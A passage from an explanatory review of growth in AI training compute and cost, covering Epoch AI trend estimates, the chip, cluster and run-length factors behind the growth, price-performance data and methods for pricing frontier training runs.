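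They also tested why their rate differed from OpenAI's. When they fitted only their 31 models from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero released in December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's 3.4. The difference therefore came from the period and the grouping. The doubling time was 4.5 months from AlphaZero to February 2022, but 5.7 months over the whole span, slower than in either part. This is because the first trend line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second begins about 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹, so a single line through both has to be flatter than either.

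This pattern could reflect a single trend that slowed after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues favoured a different explanation, that a few companies began spending far more than everyone else in 2015. In that case, combining those companies' models with the rest made growth up to 2017 look steeper than it was within either group. The higher spending explains the sudden jump, but the evidence for a separate group is thin because it rests on 16 models.

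### The 2024 update

In 2024, Sevilla and Edu Roldán updated the analysis for Epoch AI with three times as many compute estimates. To avoid picking models by eye, they replaced the large-scale category with frontier models, defined as those in the top 10 by training compute when released.

| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7× to 4.6×) |
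| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9× to 5.7×) |
| Top 10, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6× to 4.9×) |
| Top 10, with both | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× (2.8× to 4.1×) |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4× to 12.2×) |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1× to 7.3×) |

The highest rate in the table, 9.5× a year for language models, is mostly the result of language models catching up with other fields. In 2017, they were much smaller than the largest systems in those fields. They reached the overall frontier at about the time of GPT-3, and the growth of the largest ones then fell to 5.0× a year. Extending the 9.5× trend from 2020 would have predicted far larger models than developers went on to build.

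To decide whether a trend had changed, Sevilla and Roldán tried many possible break dates and scored each version with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They ruled out any break that left fewer than 10 models on one side. For the top 10, a break in about 2018 beat a single line in every bootstrap sample. The slowdown is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain because it depends on the kind of break. A line that bends gives the 4.2× in the table, while a line that can also jump gives 4.8× and scores almost as well.

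A break in the growth rate is much harder to detect if it came only a year or two before the end of the data. For all notable models, no version with a break fit reliably better than a single line, and one version's 90% interval for recent growth ran from 3.9× to more than 100,000× a year. A single line fitted to the 27 months from February 2022 to May 2024 gave growth of 4.4× a year, with an interval from 1.5× to 11.8×.

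Sevilla and Roldán recommended summarizing the growth in training compute for notable and frontier models as 4× to 5× a year. Their longer record also helps explain the earlier disagreement. Compute for the largest runs grew very fast until about 2017, which is the growth OpenAI measured. It then levelled off briefly, as Lyzhov noticed, before growing again at a slower rate.

### From GPT-3 to the largest known run

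A growth rate can be checked by starting from one model and calculating how large later record models should have been. Sevilla and Roldán did this from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. GPT-4 appeared 2.8 years after GPT-3, so growth of 4× a year predicts

3 × 10²³ × 4²·⁸ = 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and growth of 5× a year predicts 2.7 × 10²⁵. The estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ lies between them. The table continues the calculation to GPT-6 Astra.

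| Model | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Predicted at 4× a year | Predicted at 5× a year | Actual growth per year since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.5× |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.3× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.3× |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.6× |

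The first two rows are a weaker test than they look, because Sevilla and Roldán derived their rates from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only models released before June 2020, they would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Those rates predict between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a ninefold range that includes the estimate.

Grok 4, which came after the study, fell between the two predictions. GPT-6 Astra is the first record model to fall below both. Its training compute is half of what growth of 4× a year predicts and an eighth of what 5× a year predicts, which puts it about six months behind the slower path and 16 months behind the faster one.

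Starting from GPT-3 lowers all the growth rates somewhat, because GPT-3 was unusually large. The biggest language model before it, Google's Meena, came four months earlier and took about a third as much compute. Starting from Meena raises the growth rate to GPT-6 Astra from 3.6× to 3.9× a year.

### What happened after early 2025

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, lists a growth rate of 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020. The trend line for the top 5 has risen about 10,000-fold. Most of the years used to fit the 5× rate are before 2025, so a recent slowdown would change it only gradually. Adding GPT-6 Astra lowers the fitted rate in the five-model example above from 4.3× to 3.8× a year.

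The largest publicly known training run has grown much more slowly recently. It grew 2.7-fold in the 19 months from Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 1.9× a year, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant a 13-fold increase. A chart that plots the largest estimate to date, such as Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, shows a level stretch in such a period. The same stretch would appear if companies had kept building larger models but stopped publishing the details.

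Some of the slowdown is probably real. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models from the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant 56 times as much. One reason was the shift toward post-training. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers were also using a lot of compute for experiments.

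OpenAI's models are the best evidence, because missing data from rivals cannot distort a series from a single company. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, OpenAI's training compute grew tenfold in 23 months, or 3.2× a year. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, it grew 4.5-fold in 19 months, or 2.6× a year. OpenAI's spending was consistent with this growth. Epoch AI put its spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, a 1.8-fold rise. If each dollar bought 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, research compute grew about 2.7-fold.

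Even so, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out growth of 5× a year. OpenAI would have kept to that rate after GPT-4.5 if training GPT-6 Astra had taken 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 2.8 times the current estimate. Epoch AI allows for errors of that size even in estimates it labels "Confident".

For other companies, missing data is a bigger problem. Willison (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but future models would be much bigger. Outsiders have had to guess how much bigger. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos, quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculative figure of around 10²⁷ FLOP and calls it roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend would predict. Growth from GPT-3's training compute reaches 10²⁷ FLOP in April 2026 at 4× a year, or in June 2025 at 5× a year.

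*My picture of the present in AI* makes such a guess by assuming that Anthropic used 300 megawatts of its supply, enough for about 200,000 H100s. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, these chips would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, so Anthropic could have done such a run. With half as many chips or half the training time, the total would be below that of GPT-6 Astra.

There are also fewer very large models than the trend implied. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Its table up to September 2025 lists three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, bring the count to five, though later additions to the database could raise it. The shortfall fits either explanation, because a model counts only if Epoch AI can estimate its compute.

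Hardware gives a limit on training compute that doesn't depend on what developers say about their models. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that the largest site could perform over 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month with 16-bit numbers. Nine months before GPT-6 Astra's release, three months on the whole site would therefore have been enough for a larger run, so a shortage of chips there can't fully explain the flat record. But the largest training systems have not grown 5× a year either. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the 24,000 or so A100s used for GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and finds a 160-fold increase in speed over four years, or about 3.6× a year. Growth of 5× a year in training compute would also require longer runs or lower precision.

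Total computing resources have grown faster than the known training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises estimates by You that compute spending is rising 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. With the same gain in price-performance as before, their computing power would be growing about 6× and 4.5× a year. But these budgets also cover inference, so a company with many more users could increase its spending rapidly without training a larger model.

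To tell whether growth has slowed or data is missing, analysts would need to know how each developer divides its compute among final training runs, experiments and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides part of this breakdown by estimating how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use for research and inference. If research compute is growing about 5× a year and final runs take a steady share of it, some very large runs are missing from the public record. If research compute is growing more slowly, or a rising share of it goes to experiments, the slowdown is real.

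Later disclosures could also settle the question. If leaks or company statements put several models from 2025 and early 2026 well above 10²⁷ FLOP, the record was incomplete, but if the figures are only a few times 10²⁶, growth did slow. Benchmark scores are little help, as GPT-5 shows.

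## Finding out why training compute grew

A training run can use more compute because its chips are faster, it has more of them, or it lasts longer. Epoch AI found that using more chips has contributed the most to growth in the training compute of frontier models (here the top 10) since 2018, followed by longer runs and then faster chips. It is harder to establish why developers were willing to pay for this growth.

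### Three factors

Epoch AI estimated each factor's growth rate with the log-linear method it uses for training compute, and resampled the models 500 times to find a range for each rate.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 0.525 | 41% |
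| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 0.425 | 33% |
| All three multiplied | 3.6× | | 1.294 | |

The shares come from logarithms because the factors multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For the number of chips, 0.525 / 1.294 gives 41%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The product of the three rates, 3.6× a year, is lower than the 4.2× a year that Epoch AI found when it fitted training compute directly. They differ because some models lack figures for some factors, and each rate was fitted to all the models with a figure for that factor, so the three sets of models were different. When Epoch AI took only the models with all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model and fitted a trend to the results, it got 4.3× a year, which is not statistically significantly different from 4.2×.

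The ranking of the factors is uncertain because the ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run overlap. Using more chips accounts for 48% of the growth among the top 5 models, compared with 40% in the same calculation for the top 10. Utilization may be a small fourth factor. It rose about 1.1× a year in the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was so small.

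The two hardware rates, 1.41× and 1.69× a year, multiply to give growth of 2.4× a year in the computing power behind a training run. A different dataset supports this result, in which Epoch AI found that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5× a year since 2019.

The mix can be quite different for a single company. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s and GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, the number of chips rose 4× and the peak 16-bit speed per chip rose 8×, for a combined 32×. Training compute rose about 45×, which leaves 1.4× for a longer run, higher utilization or lower precision. On these figures, faster chips account for 55% of the growth and more chips for 36%. Both chip counts are uncertain, and if GPT-6 Astra used 140,000 chips, more and faster chips would account for the whole increase.

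### Faster chips

Graphics processing units (GPUs) originally had separate circuits for the different steps of drawing an image. In 2006, Nvidia replaced these with identical cores that could do a wider range of calculations, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* The next year, Nvidia released CUDA, its software for programming GPUs to do work other than graphics.

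The new design suited neural networks, whose arithmetic is mostly matrix multiplication. Each number in the resulting matrix can be calculated independently of the others, so a GPU, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, can calculate many of them together. A central processing unit (CPU) has fewer cores and is better at varied tasks done one after another. Even so, according to OpenAI, it was uncommon to use GPUs for machine learning before 2012, the year of AlexNet.

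The next large gain came from circuits built specifically for AI. In 2016 Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in one step. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while a first-generation tensor core performed 64 of each. Later generations handled larger matrices and shorter number formats, down to 4 bits in 2024.

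Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that AI chips were, on average, about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on matrix units, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers, as they were with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Ordinary 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equaled about seven years of that progress. The gains came partly from using shorter numbers and partly from designers optimizing the chips for these formats. Training runs benefited gradually, since new formats took three to four years to come into wide use.

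Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is only a little faster in the latest chips. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H200, released in late 2024, at 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, from August 2025, at 8 × 10¹³, about a fifth more.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed grew 1.62× a year, faster than the 1.41× in Epoch AI's breakdown. Part of the difference is probably because their data include the jump to tensor cores, while Epoch AI's breakdown starts just after it. When Epoch AI started its analysis in 2017 instead of 2018, its rate rose to 1.6×.

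Part of the gain in speed per chip comes from chips getting bigger. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs joins two pieces of silicon that software treats as one processor, so analysts count it as one faster chip, though they could also count it as two. Power use has grown too, from 171 watts for Nvidia's C870 in 2007 to 1,100 watts for the B300 in 2025.

Peak speed also increasingly overstates what a chip can do, because memory speed has grown more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which GPUs can move data to and from main memory doubled every 3.4 years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years.

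### What a dollar buys

Faster chips have also cost more. The launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed per chip. Estimates of speed per dollar differ in the chips they cover and the type of arithmetic they measure.

The earliest of these estimates varied widely. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that the price of a given speed was falling at a rate of tenfold every 17 years with 32-bit numbers, every 10 years with 16-bit numbers, and every 5 years with 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. At these rates, speed per dollar grows by about 15%, 26% and 58% a year. Epoch AI attributed the fastest rate to a small sample, because AI Impacts had tracked only the best chip at each date and so had nine data points. Epoch AI's own analysis covered 470 GPUs.

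| Chips | What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 32-bit speed | 1.33× | Epoch AI |
| 26 of these used in machine learning | 32-bit speed | 1.40× | Epoch AI |
| AI chips, 2010 to 2023 | 32-bit speed | 1.39× | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007 to 2025 | 16-bit speed, at launch prices | 1.41× | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | Speed multiplied by bits per number, at purchase prices | 1.49× | Epoch AI |

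The rates rise down the table, but this is weak evidence that progress has sped up. The latest rate has a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×, which includes three of the four earlier rates. It is also based on only 12 quarters of data, which cover one major change of chip generation. Without the adjustment for inflation, it falls to 1.45×, close to the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found in unadjusted prices.

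The latest figure excludes gains from using shorter numbers, because it multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers used. A chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones therefore scores the same in both formats. For a developer that moved to a shorter format during these years, operations per dollar grew by more than 1.49× a year.

Price-performance moves in jumps between chips because each chip's price-performance changes little while it is on sale. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, a dollar spent on GB200s bought 1.72 times the performance in late 2024 and 1.76 times a year later. On the same scale, the H100 rose only from 0.80 to 1.00 in almost three years, due to inflation and a gradual price cut that Epoch AI assumes, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

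Average performance per dollar therefore rises mainly when buyers change chips. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 60% in the second quarter of 2025 and 79% by the end of that year. The average rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025. Sales of the H20, a slower Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, also held down the 2024 average because it gave only about 35% as much performance per dollar as the H100.

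Google's TPU v6e scores about 2.5 times as high as Nvidia's GB300, but the two prices aren't comparable. Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

### More chips

AlexNet trained on two graphics cards (GPUs) in 2012. According to OpenAI, training runs typically used one to eight GPUs until 2014, and large runs used 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. In 2016, Google used 800 GPUs for NASv3, a system that searches for good network designs. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares that number with the 16,384 H100s Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs, more than 125 times as many as NASv3.

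These examples imply growth of about 4.5× a year from 2012 to 2016 and 1.6× a year from 2016 to 2026. The second rate is close to Epoch AI's 1.69×. The first rate is probably too high for what a single model could use, because a search for network designs can test many small networks in parallel, which is much easier than spreading one large network across the same chips.

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training examples, and the chips then combine their proposed changes to the parameters. Adding chips means processing more examples before each change, and beyond some point the extra examples improve the change very little. OpenAI gives this as one reason larger runs had limited value from 2014 to 2016. According to iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, larger batches of examples,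 searches for better model designs, specialized chips such as Google's TPUs, and faster connections between chips raised the limit over the next two years.

Developers later had to use many chips because models grew too large for one. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, more than ten H100s can hold at 80 gigabytes each. Developers split such a model across chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout the run. Fast links make this practical. Nvidia's own connection between H100s carries 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as the standard connection in servers.

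The size of a data centre is a poor guide to the size of a training run. In September 2026, Elon Musk said that xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to the Chinese news report *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (凤凰网, 2026). The total is more than five times the 100,000 chips of OpenAI's run. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists four companies that use the site, including Anthropic, and some of the chips may be serving customers instead of training models.

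### Longer runs

GPT-3's training run took about two weeks, and GPT-4's reportedly took 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI found that run length grew 1.4× a year (90% interval: 1.3× to 1.5×) for language models in the top 5 since 2020. This is a little slower than the 1.53× in the breakdown, which covers more kinds of model and starts earlier.

A run can become too long to be worthwhile, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this argument into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by time *T*. It buys its chips at time *S* and trains on them until the deadline. If *H*(*S*) is the speed that a dollar buys at time *S*, the compute per dollar is

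*H*(*S*) × (*T* − *S*)

Waiting raises the first term and lowers the second. If *H* grows at a continuous rate *g* (the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor), setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero gives

*T* − *S* = 1 / *g*

In 2022, the estimated *g* for hardware was 0.281, so the best length was about 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten it, because a developer usually has to choose its training method at the start. Epoch AI's update uses growth of 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware, which gives

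1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

At these rates, waiting a month makes each dollar of training about 12% more effective. That more than makes up for losing a twelfth of the time in a 12-month run. In a six-month run, the delay would take a sixth of the time, which is more than the gain can offset, so the developer would do better to start now. The 90% interval for the limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Using the newer price-performance rate of 1.49× would lower the central estimate to 8.0 months.

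The estimated limit also depends on whether a developer can add chips during a run. A developer that can't will also gain a larger budget by waiting to start, which lowers the 2022 estimate to 6.5 months. One that can add chips doesn't need to wait for the larger budget. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case with rising budgets, better algorithms and new chips during the run, which gives a limit of 10.2 months.

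*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023) tested the model on 95 past runs and found that developers had not behaved as the model assumes. Their GPUs were on average two and a half years old, which roughly halved the speed they got per dollar. Longer runs also didn't use less cost-effective chips than shorter runs from the same year, though the model predicts they should. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said researchers rarely plan around future hardware because its improvements are hard to predict. The model also leaves out the chips' value after the run, which makes buying them shortly before the deadline look more wasteful than it is.

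The data supported the limit better than the account of how developers decide. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues had argued that developers need not follow the formula deliberately, because those whose runs are far from the best length will fall behind. Nine months is therefore better understood as the length beyond which runs stop making economic sense than as a prediction of what companies will do.

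If run length keeps growing 1.4× a year, it will reach the limit in about May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. On the same trend, runs would last about seven months in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's run was probably shorter, since 100,000 chips at the usual utilization and 16-bit precision would have needed three to five months. This suggests that run length may already be growing more slowly, though one model isn't enough to overturn the trend.

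Once runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× (5 / 1.4) if nothing else changed. Developers could make up the difference by building their clusters faster or spreading a run across several sites.

### Why developers scaled up

More chips and longer runs cost more money, so training compute must have grown partly because developers became willing to spend more. OpenAI concluded in 2018 that cheaper computation contributed less to the growth than researchers' success in using more chips at once and their willingness to pay for them.

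One explanation for the very fast growth before 2018 is a compute overhang, meaning that researchers were using far less computing power than was available. Epoch AI suggests that early deep learning experiments were small for the hardware of their time. When researchers saw that larger networks worked better, they could expand quickly with GPUs already on the market. Runs above about 10²² FLOP then needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build.

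The record partly fits this story. GPUs suitable for general calculation existed for about six years before many AI researchers used them. The number of chips in the largest training runs then rose much faster than it has since. A cluster of 100 GPUs from 2016, each with a peak speed of 10¹³ operations a second and running at 30% utilization, would have needed more than a year to reach 10²² FLOP.

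But the limits on data parallelism suggest that researchers couldn't have used all the available chips. The timing also fits the overhang explanation poorly, because growth slowed just after tensor cores had made such runs much easier. With 100 of Nvidia's V100s, the first GPUs with tensor cores, 10²² FLOP would have taken about a month at the same utilization. The slow adoption of new number formats may explain the delay. Epoch AI says it is not confident in the overhang explanation.

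Scaling laws gave companies a better reason to pay for larger training runs. These are smooth curves that let a developer forecast the gain from a larger run. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed how to use them to plan a run, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published an improved method in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that larger scale produced about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024.

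The scaling-law papers make the spending understandable, but that doesn't show they caused it. Training compute had been growing fast for years before 2020, and growth among the largest language models slowed that year. Scaling laws may have kept growth going when costs would otherwise have held it back, though nobody can observe how much developers would have spent without them.

Commercial returns are a more recent reason. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew more than ninefold in 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Companies can use revenue to pay for larger runs and to help persuade investors to fund them. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 before ChatGPT brought in much money, so revenue can't explain those runs.

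## Working out what training costs

Training GPT-4 cost about $40 million or about $800 million, depending on what the figure includes. The higher figure is the purchase price of the chips, servers and network. The lower one covers only electricity and the value lost during the run by this equipment, which could be used again afterwards. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates both figures and compares three ways of pricing a run.

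### Three methods

The first method charges a run for the value its chips lose while they work on it. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do the same work for less, so Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip's value falls as fast as price-performance had been rising. A chip is then worth about 72% of its price after one year and 52% after two. The calculation has two steps:

value at start = purchase price × 0.72^(years since the chip became available)

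hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the annual rate at which the chip is losing value when the run begins. Over a full year it loses only 28%, because the loss shrinks as the value falls. The purchase price includes the chip's share of the server and network, which roughly double the price of the chip alone. Electricity is a separate, smaller cost.

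The second method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud provider. Cottier and colleagues used the price for a three-year commitment, even for shorter runs, because providers had quoted them rates well below public list prices.

The third method also counts the cost of experiments before the final run and the pay of research staff. It needs much more information, and Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models.

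### One model priced twice

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters that BigScience, an international research collaboration, released in 2022. Its final training run took 1,161,261 hours of A100 time. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020, and with its share of the server (a factor of 1.66) and the network (1.23) the price comes to about $30,600. If training began 1.6 years after A100s became available, each was by then worth about $18,300. The hardware cost is

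$18,300 × (1,161,261 / 8,760) × 0.32 = about $780,000

Electricity adds less than $100,000, bringing the total to between $0.8 million and $0.9 million, in line with the published estimate. The rental method gives $1.99 million.

The first method therefore puts the cost of an hour of A100 time at about $0.73, and the second puts it at $1.71. A cloud provider's price also has to cover the building, staff, maintenance, idle hours and a profit, all of which the first method leaves out. For the models Cottier and colleagues studied, rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average.

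Only two known costs were available to check the methods against. BLOOM's final training run used 37% of the energy of a project funded by a €3 million grant, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million, closer to the first method's estimate. For OPT-175B, a 2022 Meta model, the engineers' logbook lists 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method's estimate was 25% below that, and the first method's was 65% below.

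The first method suits developers that own their chips and the second suits those that rent them, but neither is precise. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate under the first method, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Costs are even harder to estimate for Google's models, because Google doesn't sell its TPUs. Cottier and colleagues took an average of the TPUs' estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU, which gave about $5,000 per chip.

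### From 2.4× to 3.5× a year

By the first method, the cost of training a frontier model grew 2.4× a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Estimates based on rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5× a year, because doubling every estimate doesn't change the growth rate. Excluding models trained on TPUs made more difference, raising the rate to about 3× a year.

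Epoch AI's dashboard now lists 3.5× a year, without an explanation for the increase. One way to look for the reason is an identity that links the growth rates:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

At current rates, 3.5× growth in spending multiplied by 1.49× growth in compute per dollar gives 5.2×, close to the measured 5× growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute and better value for the rest. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts often work out a model's chip-hours, and hence its cost, from its training compute, so an error in compute carries over into the cost.

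The older estimates of growth in spending and price-performance don't account for the measured growth in compute. Cottier and colleagues assumed that price-performance grew 1.38× a year. With spending growing 2.4× a year, compute would have grown 3.3× a year, well below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured for the top 10 models from 2018 to May 2024. Compute per dollar would have had to grow 1.75× a year to match the measured rate. Much of the difference probably arises because the 1.38× rate is for 32-bit arithmetic, while developers in those years were moving to the much faster 16-bit format on tensor cores. A developer can make that switch only once, so later growth in compute had to come more from spending.

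The mix of models matters too, as Epoch AI's cost estimates for single runs show. The last column divides compute by cost.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
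| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

Gemini Ultra, trained on TPUs, looks very cheap, since it would have cost $95 million at GPT-4's compute per dollar. Several models like it near the end of the series pull the fitted growth rate down. Among the GPU-trained models, cost rose about 2.9× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.0× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Compute per dollar grew 1.5× a year in the first period and 1.3× in the second. This fits the explanation about number formats, but the costs are rounded too heavily for it to be strong evidence. The change from 2.4× to 3.5× therefore probably exaggerates how much cost growth has sped up.

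The latest record model, GPT-6 Astra, instead suggests slower growth in cost. If compute per dollar rose 1.49× a year between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the newer model's final run cost about $600 million. Cost growth of 3.5× a year from Grok 4 would have given $2.2 billion. Extending the older rate of 2.4× a year from GPT-4, as Cottier and colleagues did, gives about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

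### The final run and everything before it

All these figures are for final training runs. To estimate the compute for a model's whole development, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the final run's compute by between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence was limited but consistent. Smaller versions accounted for at least 14% of the compute for GPT-3 and about 63% for BLOOM, and OPT-175B's developers put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. The adjustment raised GPT-4's estimated hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million.

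Staff cost nearly as much as hardware in some projects. Cottier and colleagues assumed that median pay was $330,000 a year, including company shares, and that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the model. On these assumptions, staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share. Its paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4, but many of the 941 may have done very little.

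OpenAI's budget for 2024 suggests that final runs are an even smaller part of the total. Epoch AI used press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant $1 billion a year for two years, which brought research compute to $2 billion and research and training together to $5 billion. It then estimated the rental cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to March 2025. The largest run was GPT-4.5's, estimated at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

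The final runs cost about $500 million in total, or roughly 10% of spending on research and training compute. Of OpenAI's total compute spending that year, about 7% went to final runs, 26% to inference and two-thirds to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If "multiple years" meant three, the final runs' share of research and training compute would fall from 10% to 8%, so this assumption has little effect on the estimate. A bigger weakness is that the estimate relies on documents OpenAI prepared for investors in September 2024, when the last quarter's figures were still forecasts.

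In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated each model's training compute, converted it to chip-hours, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

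Denain and Wu had reason to expect higher shares at companies behind the frontier, because a follower can learn from papers, rumours and the leading models' output which ideas work, and so skip many experiments. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. Even MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12%, although that figure is too low because the research spending still includes what was spent on them.

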